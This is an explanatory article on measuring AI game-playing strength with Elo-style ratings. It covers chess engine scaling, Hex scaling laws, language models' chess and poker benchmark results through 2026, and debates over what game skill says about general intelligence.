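The losses from single halvings vary erratically, partly because some matches had only 100 games. Games between copies of one engine may also exaggerate the gaps, so the 1903 figure may be lower than Stockfish would score against people. But the same reduction in computing lowered the rating by about nine times as many points at the bottom as at the top, a pattern far too strong to be chance.

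### Better software or faster machines?

The essay also matches Stockfish's speeds to those of home computers from earlier years. It estimates that Stockfish 8, released in 2016, could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC from 1997, when IBM needed a special-purpose machine to do so. PC engines reached that level only in about 2006, so PCs were fast enough for championship chess roughly a decade before anyone had written the software. The estimate is rough because the experiment didn't reproduce all the limits of old machines, such as their small memories, and a programmer could have adapted Stockfish to suit them better.

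A sequel, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, to estimate how much of the recent progress came from hardware and how much from software. A good home processor became about eight times faster over that period. With eight times the computing power, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points, but it needed 32 times as much to match Stockfish 13. On equal hardware, the newer version was 379 points stronger according to CCRL, and 631 points stronger in the Stockfish team's own tests, which pit versions of Stockfish against each other.

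The essay divides 189 by each of these gaps and concludes that hardware explains 30% to 50% of the progress. This estimate is too high because both gaps come from games on equal hardware, so they measure only the improvement in software. The total should also include the 189 points gained from faster machines. Hardware's share is then 189 out of 568 points, or 33%, using CCRL's gap, and 23% using the team's. Measured in doublings of computing power, software was worth five and hardware three, which gives hardware a similar share of 38%. The 189 points and the 32-fold factor come from games lasting 30 seconds or less, and longer games might give a different split.

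Regan describes a test that points the same way, in which a 2014 engine running on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware fifty times as fast. But hardware and software progress aren't fully separate. Stockfish's developers check each change to the program by playing thousands of fast games, so faster machines also help them write better software.

### Scaling laws in Hex

Tests of finished commercial engines leave many variables uncontrolled. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) instead trained about 200 neural networks from scratch at Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and varied network size, training length and board size, from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 versions during training and had each pair with the same board size play 1,024 games.

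Hex has a better reference point for ratings than chess or Go because an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones could therefore set perfect play at zero and measure how far below it each network was. The best networks played as well as MoHex.

Between random play and perfect play, ten times as much training computation added about 500 points, or 150 points per doubling. Jones summarizes this by saying that a program with twice the computation wins about two-thirds of the games. He compares it to a contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins exactly two-thirds of the time, which corresponds to 120 points per doubling. Jones acknowledges that the resemblance may be a coincidence.

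Each step up in board size widened the gap between random and perfect play by about 500 points and multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Results on small boards predicted results on larger ones well. Search could also replace training. On the 9×9 board, a network with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

Other games don't always follow such a neat curve. If a player's strength $\gamma$ grows as a power of computation $C$, Elo's formula turns it into a straight line:

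$$\gamma \propto C^{\alpha} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{gain per tenfold increase} = 400\,\alpha \text{ points}$$

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, report that strength in Connect Four and Pentago follows power laws of this kind for both computation and network size. But in checkers and the African board game Oware, larger networks improved only up to a point and then got worse. These networks had not reached perfect play, since Oware networks trained with other settings scored higher. Neumann and Gros noticed that games of checkers and Oware converge on a fairly small number of endings, so those positions appear unusually often in training. The largest networks learned the endings better but misjudged early positions that mattered more.

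### What is 100 points worth?

Curves like these are useful for measuring progress within one game, as long as the opponents and time limits stay the same. They can express a software improvement as a multiple of computing power, as in the 32-fold difference between the two versions of Stockfish. They are much less reliable for predicting when a new method will arrive. In December 2014 Regan calculated that if Go's extra levels of skill took as long to climb as those in chess, the best humans would stay ahead of programs for another 99 years. Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo less than fifteen months later. Regan had warned Go players not to count on the estimate, because better algorithms had produced sudden jumps in chess.

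A lead of 100 points always means an expected score of 64%, but the computation or training needed to gain 100 points varies widely. In the Stockfish 8 experiment, it took less than 25% more computation at the bottom of the range and about 16 times as much for the last 100 points at the top. In Hex, it took about 60% more training. A gain of 100 points would cover only a twentieth of the human range in chess, but most of the distance between the bottom 1% and the top 1% of regular players in Lambrecht's standard hold'em tournaments. A program that gains 100 points a year in two games may therefore be making rapid progress in one and hardly any in the other.

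## How do language models score against game programs and human players?

Chess engines and Go programs each play a single game. Language models, the general AI systems behind chatbots, learn mainly from text and can be asked to play any game that has a written notation. In mid-November 2026, the best of them were rated about 2,000 to 2,250 on the Lichess scale for slow chess, roughly the level of a good club player. Poker was harder for them, and every model in a March 2026 test lost to a leading program by a wide margin.

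A language model's rating needs more explanation than an engine's because the model can lose without being outplayed. It may choose an illegal move, reply in a format the testing software can't read, or run out of time. Testers decide how many retries to allow, and their choice can change a rating by hundreds of points.

### Four ratings for o3

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing before it answers. Users can set how much of this reasoning it does. Its chess rating ranged from 758 to 1,686 across four assessments.

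The lowest figure comes from Kolasani and colleagues, who first had 44 models play 30 chess games each against an opponent that moves at random. On each turn, a model can request the board or a list of legal moves before it moves, but it can't see the earlier moves. It forfeits the game if it gives three invalid replies in a row or takes ten exchanges without moving. Models that don't reason before answering won 0.7% of these games on average and forfeited 71.9%. By comparison, Saplin, who started the project, found that when two random players meet, the one with White wins about 10.5% of the time.

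At low effort, o3 won 27 of its 30 games and drew the other three, so it then played about 30 games against the engine Dragon at each of levels 1 to 5 and at level 10. Its rating of 758 is based on those games and the Chess.com ratings that Dragon's makers estimate for each level.

Kaggle, Google's site for machine-learning competitions, opened its Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess tournament between language models. According to Tontuftechies' *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* (2025), models read the position and earlier moves as text, with no list of legal moves, and get three more tries after an illegal move before they forfeit. Most of the games took place outside the televised tournament. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* had announced more than a hundred games for every pair of models, while Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports at least 40. To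 relate the models' results to human play, the organisers also had them play Stockfish at its four lowest levels.

Chessdom gives the resulting estimates as 1,686 for o3 and 1,395 for xAI's Grok 4. (Tontuftechies has 2,500 for o3, which is probably a mistake, because its figure for Grok 4 is within two points of Chessdom's.)

In the tournament final, o3 beat Grok 4 by 4–0. Magnus Carlsen estimated o3's rating at about 1,200 and Grok 4's at about 800, according to The Independent's *Grok vs OpenAI*. The score fits both Carlsen's 400-point gap and the 291-point gap in Kaggle's estimates. Ignoring draws, a player with a 400-point lead would win 4–0 about two-thirds of the time, and one with a 291-point lead about half the time.

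The fourth figure is from ChessBenchLLM, a hobby site that rates models on the Lichess scale for slow games. It rated o3 at 1,334 after 27 games, with a 95% interval from 1,079 to 1,589.

| Source | Help with legal moves | Link to human ratings | o3's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolasani and colleagues | List on request, three attempts | Dragon's levels (Chess.com) | 758 |
| Carlsen | – | His own judgement | about 1,200 |
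| ChessBenchLLM | No list, two attempts | Engines with Lichess ratings | 1,334 |
| Game Arena | No list, four attempts | Stockfish's levels | 1,686 |

The ratings differ partly because they use different scales. Average ratings are much lower on Chess.com than on Lichess, so 758 puts o3 a little above the typical Chess.com member, while 1,334 puts it below the typical Lichess member. Carlsen's figure of 1,200 can't be a current FIDE rating, since FIDE no longer lists anyone below 1,400, and is probably best read as a comparison with casual players.

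Game Arena bases its "estimated human rating" on Stockfish levels whose own ratings come from games against other engines, so the estimate is less closely tied to human players than its name implies.

Reasoning effort also affects a model's rating. Kolasani and colleagues ran o3 at its low setting, while Game Arena ran models at their makers' default settings. On ChessBenchLLM, a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is rated 1,225 at low effort and 1,507 at medium, a gain of 282 points with a margin of error of about 270.

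### What a forfeit costs

Kolasani and colleagues changed one condition at a time for two smaller models, though none of these tests did so for o3. They again used 30 games per condition against the random mover. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 73.3% under the usual rules and 96.7% when the software put the board and the legal moves in the prompt, so that the model only had to choose a move. Under Elo's formula, those scores correspond to leads of about 175 and 585 points over the random mover, although the model's chess knowledge had not changed.

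Without the list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini's score dropped from 61.7% to 36.7%, while o4-mini's rose to 86.7%, though that rise could be luck. Supplying the list therefore helps some models much more than others.

Forfeits also distort a rating in a way that depends on the opposition. Suppose a model forfeits a share $f$ of its games no matter who it is playing. Even if it wins all the others, its measured lead over an opponent can't exceed

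$$D_{\max} = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{1-f}{f}$$

A model that forfeits 10% of its games can earn a performance rating at most 382 points above its opponent's rating. Dragon's level 1 counts as 250, so such a model could earn no more than 632 against it, even if it otherwise played like a grandmaster. Games against weak opponents would therefore pull its overall rating down.

Kolasani and colleagues counted timeouts as losses in the Dragon games, and they noticed that OpenAI's models timed out more often at higher effort settings. A setting that improves a model's chess could therefore lower its rating. Timeouts may be why o3's overall rating was lower than its scores against levels 5 and 10 implied.

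The number of retries matters because even a small error rate adds up over a game. On ChessBenchLLM, 99.2% of o3's moves were legal at the first attempt. If a model with that rate had no retries, it would lose 27% of 40-move games through an illegal move. If it had one retry per move, and the retry failed no more often than the first attempt, it would lose about one game in 400 this way. The true rate with one retry is probably higher, since a model that has misread the board is likely to misread it again.

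ChessBench (2026), a different project despite the similar name, focuses on illegal moves. Its "coherence" score reflects how well a model keeps track of the position, and people who know the rules score about 1. In July 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 0.915, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764 and o3 scored 0.716. ChessBench attributes the models' weak play to losing track of the board, and reports that they improve sharply when software tracks it for them. If this is right, a test that supplies the board and the legal moves measures how well a model chooses among moves, while one that supplies neither also measures its memory of the position.

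### Maia as a rung

Several testers use Maia, the network that imitates human players, as a fixed opponent. ChessBenchLLM fixes the ratings of two versions at what they earned in slow games on Lichess. Maia-1100, which imitates people rated 1100, is rated 1628, and Maia-1900, which imitates people rated 1900, is rated 1816. The programs are only 188 points apart, although the players they imitate are 800 points apart.

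ChessArena, another benchmark for language models, also includes Maia-1100. Wizwand's *SOTA Chess benchmarks and papers with code*, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Maia-1100 first on ChessArena with a rating of 2,220. The same program is therefore associated with three numbers, 1,100, 1,628 and 2,220. Beating Maia-1100 shows only that a model is stronger than Maia-1100, and anyone who converts that result into a human rating has to choose one of these numbers.

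Maia, a program that imitates fairly weak players, ranks first on ChessArena, above every language model on the list. On ChessBenchLLM, 20 of the listed models and settings now have higher ratings than Maia-1100. ChessArena probably lists mostly older models.

### Ratings in November 2026

These are some of ChessBenchLLM's ratings from mid-November 2026, with the reasoning effort in brackets:

| Model | Games | Rating | 95% interval | Estimated FIDE rating |
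|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 13 | 2,243 | 2,038–2,449 | 2,132 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 18 | 2,178 | 1,973–2,384 | 2,040 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (medium) | 36 | 2,025 | 1,902–2,148 | 1,806 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 61 | 1,996 | 1,895–2,096 | 1,763 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 11 | 1,867 | 1,637–2,098 | 1,652 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 118 | 1,643 | 1,545–1,741 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 23 | 1,587 | 1,416–1,758 | – |
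| o3 | 27 | 1,334 | 1,079–1,589 | – |

The FIDE estimates come from a survey of people who play both on Lichess and in federation events, so they are less reliable for programs.

Google's models have led for most of the year. In February, Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top chess ratings there. The order within the newest generation is less certain. Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by 247 points, with a margin of error of about 229, and the highest of more than a hundred ratings is probably due partly to luck. Claude Fable 5.2 has played only 11 games at high effort, and its rating interval overlaps those of all the models above it in the table.

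One result suggests that the top ratings may be too high. To test the best models, the site added its strongest fixed opponent, an engine called Eubos rated 2,357. Eubos has won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other, so it has dropped only half a point. If it had played mostly models rated around 2,000, it should have dropped about seven. Its actual score would be expected against opponents with an average rating of about 1,500.

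Ratings at the bottom of the scale depend on an arbitrary choice. ChessBenchLLM fixes its random mover at 400 because Lichess gives no lower rating, and dozens of models rate below it, some with negative ratings. The choice affects the best models much less, because their ratings depend mostly on results against stronger opponents.

The same model can also get very different ratings from two tests that use the same human scale. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) tested models against eight engines with known or estimated Lichess ratings. They rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2,201, close to its ChessBenchLLM rating of 2,178. But they rated GPT-5.6 Sol at 2,071, which is 484 points above its ChessBenchLLM rating, and the margin of error on that difference is only about 245. Both tests used the same effort setting. They started every game from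 one of two standard openings and used no opponent rated below 1,978, so either the set openings or the choice of opponents may have helped Sol.

Testers rate language models on small samples of games because each game is expensive. A GPT-6 Astra game on ChessBenchLLM costs at least $1.58, and Bhaskar and colleagues often paid more than $15 for a GPT-5.6 Sol game. Someone testing a chess engine can play thousands of games for the price of electricity.

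None of the ratings in the table come from games against people. The site's author expects models to do worse against human opponents, who are better at finding a systematic weakness and exploiting it repeatedly.

### Losing to GTO Wizard AI

Poker offers a more precise comparison, because AIVAT can remove much of the luck. Provost and colleagues had each language model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, with both sides starting every hand with 200 big blinds. The models received the history of the hand as text and had no calculators or other tools. Some of the results from March 2026 were:

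| Player | Win rate (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (extra-high reasoning) | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high reasoning) | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 4.5 |
| Grok 4 (high reasoning) | −60.0 | 15.1 |
| Always fold | −64.6 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | −64.9 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 25.6 |
| Random actions | −284.9 | 30.0 |
| Always bet everything | −380.6 | 4.3 |

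OpenAI's models improved by 120 bb/100 in less than three years, far more than chance could explain. The order at the top is unclear, because GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are within 4.4 bb/100 of one another. GPT-5.3 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 14.8 bb/100, with a margin of error of about 10.6, so that difference is probably real.

A player that always folds lost 64.6 bb/100 against GTO Wizard AI, so a model that loses more than this would have lost less by folding every hand. GPT-4 lost more than twice as much. The always-folding player would lose 75 bb/100 to an opponent who always raised, but it lost less to GTO Wizard AI, which sometimes folds first and gives up its own forced bet. If GTO Wizard AI does so in a share $q$ of the hands in which it acts first, the loss is $75(1-q)$, so $q$ must be about 14%.

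Nobody has measured a human player on this scale. The closest comparison is the 14.7 bb/100 that four specialists lost to Libratus in the same form of the game. GPT-5.3 lost 16, but the two results aren't directly comparable because poker win rates depend on the opponent, and GTO Wizard AI may be stronger than Libratus was. The specialists also spent their evenings looking for weaknesses in Libratus, while each model played from the same written instructions throughout. The company could calibrate the scale by inviting a few specialists to play 5,000 hands each under the same rules.

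GTO Wizard AI plays close to equilibrium, so it also doesn't exploit predictable play as a good human would. GPT-5.3 is predictable. When it is the big blind and faces a raise, it reraises only with its very best hands and calls with almost everything else. A person who noticed this could fold to the reraise and lose very little. The models also vary their actions much less than an equilibrium strategy does. Their losses to a strong player who studied them might therefore be greater than those in the table.

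Some of the mistakes have little to do with strategy. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its own hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit, or the reverse. Like an illegal move in chess, this is a failure to keep track of the state of the game.

GTO Wizard owns the opponent program, runs the test, employs all four of the paper's authors and sells poker training based on the program, so it has an interest in showing that the program is hard to beat. AIVAT limits how far poor estimates could bias the scores, and a loss of 16 bb/100 is too large to depend on small choices. The bigger risk for later readers is that the company plans to keep improving its program, which would make new models look worse than old ones of the same strength. GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* addresses this by recording which version each model played. According to the leaderboard,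 no language model has yet won.

All these scores are out of date as a ranking because they predate the GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5 families. Repeating the tests would be slow and expensive, since GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands took 636 hours of computing time and cost $1,915.

Other poker tests have language models play one another. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at a ten-seat table, and GPT-5.2 came first with a rating of 1,131.8. That rating isn't calibrated against human players or established poker programs, and with ten seats, GPT-5.2 may have led because it was best at taking money from the weakest models. Game Arena added two-player no-limit hold'em in February 2026, also played between models. At that point it covered chess, poker and the party game Werewolf, but not Go or Mahjong.

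### When the model writes the player

A language model can also compete by writing a program that plays the game. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to write poker bots, which then played in a six-player round-robin tournament. Each model had five rounds to improve its bot. Claude 4 Sonnet's bot came first. Higher-ranked bots tended to play a balanced or aggressive style, while lower-ranked ones were more defensive.

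Such a test rates the bot that the model wrote. The model finishes its work before the first hand, so it can't misread its cards or run out of time during the game. The tournament measures how well the model can program, how much it knows about poker strategy and how well it uses five rounds of feedback. A model that plays badly itself might still write a strong bot, because a program can calculate odds exactly and the model can draw on decades of published methods.

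A bot written by a language model can easily play thousands of hands, so luck in the cards is a minor problem. A larger problem is that the same model may write a good bot on one attempt and a broken one on the next. If a model writes three bots and each plays 100,000 hands, researchers learn a lot about those bots but still have only three samples of what the model can do. Kumar and colleagues averaged over several trials for this reason.

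The result also depends on the conditions under which the model writes the program. A model should write a better program if it is allowed to consult existing code, run test matches or work for several days. A fair comparison of two models' programs therefore requires that both models worked under the same limits.

### What is Queen's 2,697 a rating of?

Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton University developed Queen, which can choose a chess move and explain it in words. According to the paper's abstract, Queen plays at the level of a typical grandmaster, with a rating of 2,697. That is 496 points above the best general language model in the same test.

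Queen has two main parts. One is a 240-million-parameter network from the engine Leela Chess Zero, which plays at 2,987 on the same scale without looking ahead. The other is SmolLM3, a small general language model with almost no training in chess. Connecting layers let the language model use the engine network's internal description of the board while it writes.

Queen's connecting layers first learned to answer simple questions about positions, such as which pieces stand on a given line or what the legal moves are. Queen then trained on about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. In each of seven further rounds, Queen analysed the positions that would follow its three most promising moves, another language model combined those analyses into one explanation, and Queen trained on the result. When all three moves were mistakes, Stockfish supplied a good one. The researchers discarded any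 new explanation that Stockfish judged worse than the one it was meant to replace.

Queen's rating rose from 1,782 before the seven rounds to 2,697 after them. The final rating is based on a score of 22 points in 32 games, four against each of eight engines. Ignoring draws, the margin of error is about 160 points either way, so the rating could be anywhere from about 2,535 to 2,860. That range includes the median Lichess blitz ratings that Bhaskar and colleagues give for grandmasters (2,730) and International Masters (2,560). The gain of 915 points is too large to be explained by chance, but a drop of 105 points in the fifth round could easily be luck.

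Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) argues that the engine provides the grandmaster strength and the language model only describes it. As evidence, the article says that removing the engine network lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points, from 2,697 to 514. The argument is reasonable, but it is wrong to subtract one rating from the other.

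Bhaskar and colleagues didn't remove the network from the finished Queen. They trained a version without it as far as the end of the copying stage, when the full system had a rating of 1,782. Nor is 514 a measurement. It is the figure they give to any player that loses all 32 games, and Elo's formula has no finite rating for such a player. The weakest of the eight opponents had a rating of 1,978, so even a player rated 1,800 would lose every game about one time in twenty. Three very different systems received the same 514:

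| System | Rating | First move not a mistake, on 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Queen's first version | 1,782 | 73.9% |
| C1-4B, another small model trained for chess | 514 | 43.2% |
| First version without the engine network | 514 | 9.7% |
| First version without the question-and-answer stage | 514 | 1.3% |

The network's importance is much clearer from the puzzles than from the ratings. Without the network, the share of acceptable first moves fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. The version that kept the network but skipped the question-and-answer stage did even worse, so the network is of little use until the language model has learned to read its output.

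The rating of 2,697 is therefore for a combined system. The knowledge of how to judge a position comes from the engine network, and the rest of Queen has learned to turn it into moves and words, with a loss of about 290 rating points. Sample explanations from a leading language model contributed little to Queen's strength. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced them with text generated from a template, the system was stronger at every stage they compared, and its rating after three rounds of improvement was 2,497 instead of 2,346.

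Queen doesn't always repeat the network's choice. In a test of 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, it chose a different move from the network 53.8% of the time. This shows that Queen chooses somewhat independently among good moves, but not that the language model could have found those moves without the network.

Novaknown also objects that the scale relies on Leela's networks, which are in the same family as Queen's network. Four of the eight opponents ran on Leela's software. The objection is fair because games between related programs can exaggerate differences in strength, as they did for AlphaGo, but nobody has measured the effect here. Games against a few dozen titled players on Lichess would settle whether Queen plays at grandmaster level against people.

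Comparing Queen with GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.1 Pro is a fair way to judge which system gives a chess student better moves. It is weak evidence of which language model is better at working out moves for itself, because Queen draws on a near-superhuman chess network, while the other two rely on what they learned from text.

### Do puzzle ratings work for models?

Testing a model on puzzles takes less work than having it play whole games. Lichess rates each puzzle by treating every attempt as a game between the person and the puzzle, so a puzzle that strong players fail to solve gets a high rating. If the puzzles that are hard for people were also hard for models, researchers could give a model a few hundred of them and estimate its strength from the difficulty at which it starts to fail.

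Bhaskar and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that puzzle scores reliably measure strength in full games. The researchers used 1,000 puzzles with difficulty ratings from 609 to 2,905, and counted a first move as acceptable unless it lowered the expected score by ten percentage points or more. Queen's first version found an acceptable first move in 73.9% of the puzzles, compared with 53.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. Yet their ratings in full games were similar, at 1,782 for Queen's first version and 1,822 for Luna.

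Training probably explains part of the mismatch, since a quarter of the positions in the explanations that Queen was first trained to copy were puzzles. Similarly, C1-4B lost every game it played but did slightly better on the puzzles (43.2%) than on 1,000 ordinary positions from human games (38.8%), whereas Queen and the three leading models in the test all did better on the ordinary positions. A solver also knows that a puzzle has something to find, and missing it loses only that puzzle, while a single blunder in a game can undo 40 good moves.

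These overall scores can't show whether the puzzles a model fails are the ones people find hard. A researcher could check by grouping puzzles into bands of 200 rating points and comparing the model's success in each band with the share that Elo's formula predicts. For a person with a puzzle rating of 1,800, that share is 91% on puzzles rated 1,400, 50% on puzzles rated 1,800 and 9% on puzzles rated 2,200. A model whose success falls more slowly than this must be missing some easy puzzles and solving some very hard ones, so a single puzzle rating would describe it badly. The puzzles would also have to be new, because Lichess publishes its collection and a model may have seen the answers in training.

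## Does skill at a game say anything about ability elsewhere?

Early AI researchers studied chess because they hoped it would teach them about intelligence in general. Monty Newborn, who wrote chess programs and organised tournaments for them, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013) that the pioneers wanted a problem they could use to study how smart computers could be, and "backed into" chess.

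Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, traces why early researchers worked on chess. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued in 1950 that chess had sharply defined rules and was neither trivial nor impossibly hard. He thought a good chess program would force people either to accept that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended spending expensive computer time on chess by calling it the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed in laboratories.

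### Racing fruit flies

*How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) reports that many people rushed to say Deep Blue's 1997 victory had no bearing on AI. John McCarthy thought chess was a good subject but that researchers had misused it. In *AI as Sport* (1997), he compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if scientists had spent decades breeding fruit flies to race, learning a little but mostly producing fast flies.

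McCarthy named three things human players do that programs would need for harder problems. People consider only a few promising moves, apply what they learned in one position to similar ones, and divide the board into parts to analyse separately. Some early programs did the first two, but programmers dropped both when faster computers made it easier to search everything. No program had been able to divide the board well. McCarthy imagined chess on an 8-by-32 board, where he expected people to play almost as well as usual while programs could no longer search deeply.

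He also thought that Go programs would have to divide the board into parts. AlphaGo did concentrate on promising moves, as he wanted, but it beat the best humans without an explicit method for dividing the board. For chess, he proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, such as one second per move on identical personal computers, so that better ideas would matter more than faster machines.

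Ensmenger agrees that trying to win tournaments led researchers towards fast search, and concludes that computer chess produced few fundamental insights. Kasparov was more positive in an editorial on AlphaZero, arguing that chess still had a role as a "laboratory of cognition".

### What a chess rating proves

McCarthy's complaint was about what researchers had learned. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, asks what a program's skill shows about the program itself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

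1. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it with general abilities that also help with other tasks.
2. Developers can give a program skill without those abilities, either by building in knowledge of the game or by training the program on enough examples.
3. Neither method requires the program to handle anything its developers did not prepare it for.
4. A program's skill at a game its developers chose in advance therefore doesn't show general ability.

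Deep Blue is Chollet's example of built-in knowledge. His example of training data is a program that stores the right action for a huge number of situations and, when it meets a new one, copies the action from the most similar case. Given unlimited examples from any video game, it could play that game well, but it would be no better prepared for a different one. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably. The program could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

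Chollet proposes defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker doubts that this efficiency is all there is to intelligence but accepts it as one sign of intelligence. The argument about games doesn't depend on the definition, because its conclusion follows from the second and third premises alone.

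In people, chess skill is only weakly related to cognitive ability. A 2016 meta-analysis by Burgoyne and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.24, which means each accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Learning chess doesn't seem to improve other abilities much either. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of chess lessons for children and found that the apparent benefits for schoolwork were small and mostly disappeared in better-controlled studies. Even for people, then, a chess rating is a poor substitute for testing the ability of interest.

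### Players not built for the game

Google gave the standard reply to Chollet when it launched Game Arena. Google argued that a language model, unlike the chess engine Stockfish, was not built for any particular game, so its results should be better evidence of its general ability to plan and solve problems.

This weakens Chollet's second premise but doesn't refute it. Language models learn from text that includes chess games and commentary, and a developer can add more. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model from 2023, has a ChessBenchLLM rating about 300 points above o3's, although o3 is far better at mathematics and programming. The older model's rating probably comes from the chess games in its training data.

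Researchers could reduce the problem by changing the rules. If a model plays well under normal rules but badly when, for example, knights move differently, most of its skill probably comes from familiar patterns. Human players would also lose some of their strength, so they could take the same test.

### Does chess skill go with coding?

If game ratings reflect general ability, models that play better should also do better at other tasks. Kolasani and colleagues compared language models' chess ratings with their scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, and found a correlation of 0.686 with a p-value of 0.089. These figures imply a sample of seven models.

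With seven models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be very strong or absent. The sample also lacked variety, since six of the eight entries with chess ratings were o3-mini and o4-mini, each at three levels of reasoning effort. More reasoning could improve both scores even if chess and programming draw on different abilities.

Even if skill at a game correlated highly with skill in another field, a program could be much better at one than the other. Kolasani and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 was rated above 89% of competitors on the programming site Codeforces, while o3 at low effort was only slightly better than the average Chess.com member.

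There is much more data on whether skill at one game predicts skill at another. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe Game Arena's current system and give separate ratings for ten games. A rank correlation, which compares the order of the models in two lists, shows how closely the other games follow chess:

| Game compared with chess | Models | Rank correlation |
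|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 39 | 0.66 |
| Dots and Boxes | 39 | 0.43 |
| Two-player no-limit poker | 28 | 0.34 |

The models that lead in chess tend to lead in checkers too, but the correlation between chess and poker results is weak enough to be chance. These correlations are modest given that the models range from small, cheap ones to the most capable, because a large difference in general ability should show up in every game.

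Correlations also can't show whether teaching a model a game would improve it at anything else, because newer models tend to be better at many things. A fair test would train one copy of a model on games and another copy for equally long on something unrelated, then compare them on tasks that neither had practised. The second copy needs training too, because any training might teach a model to reason for longer or follow instructions better.

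Kolasani and colleagues note that a chess engine's skill doesn't transfer to any other task. Researchers have used some of the underlying methods elsewhere, but someone still has to build or train a new system for each task.

### Votes between chatbots

Rating formulas have moved beyond games more easily than game skill has. Chatbot Arena shows people two models' answers to the same request and asks which is better. It treats each vote as the result of a game and fits ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

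$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}, \qquad R_i = 400\,\log_{10}\gamma_i$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the model's strength and $R_i$ is its rating. This is Elo's formula written another way, so a rating lead now predicts a share of the votes.

The rules of chess determine who won, but a vote records which answer someone liked more. People may prefer a longer or better-formatted answer, or a confident one that is wrong. Plomecka and colleagues mention later analyses that correct for the style of the answers or rank models separately by type of request. These corrections help, but they don't show whether a voter noticed a factual error.

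Easy requests can also make it hard to tell a better model from a weaker one. When both answers are equally good, people can only choose at random, which brings the models' ratings closer together, just as draws do for chess engines.

The list's operators can fix one model's rating as an anchor, but the number they choose is arbitrary. The requests and the voters also change, so the same two models might get a different result a year later. In chess, by contrast, the rules stay the same, and an old engine on the same hardware remains the same opponent.

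The scale usually doesn't include humans either. A top-rated model may write better answers than any expert or worse ones than most experts, and its rating would be the same. The operators could find out by adding answers from, say, doctors or programmers without telling voters which ones they were. This would be slow and expensive, but a few hundred such answers would show roughly how people rank.

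### Ten games in one ranking

In Game Arena, the rules of each game again decide who wins. In November 2026 it covered 39 language models and 147,015 matches. Five of its ten games are board games in which both players see the whole board: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. The others are poker, bargaining, a version of Hex with hidden moves, and two team games, one about word clues and one about collecting coins.

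Plomecka and colleagues reduce every match to a win, draw or loss, so that they don't have to compare poker chips with captured boxes. They then find the ratings that maximise

$$\sum_g \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{m \in g}\bigl[s_m \log p_m + (1-s_m)\log(1-p_m)\bigr]$$

where $N_g$ is the number of matches in game $g$, $s_m$ is one model's score in match $m$ and $p_m$ is the score its rating predicts. Dividing by $N_g$ gives each game the same total weight. Without it, poker's 29,932 matches would count more than three times as much as chess's 8,838.

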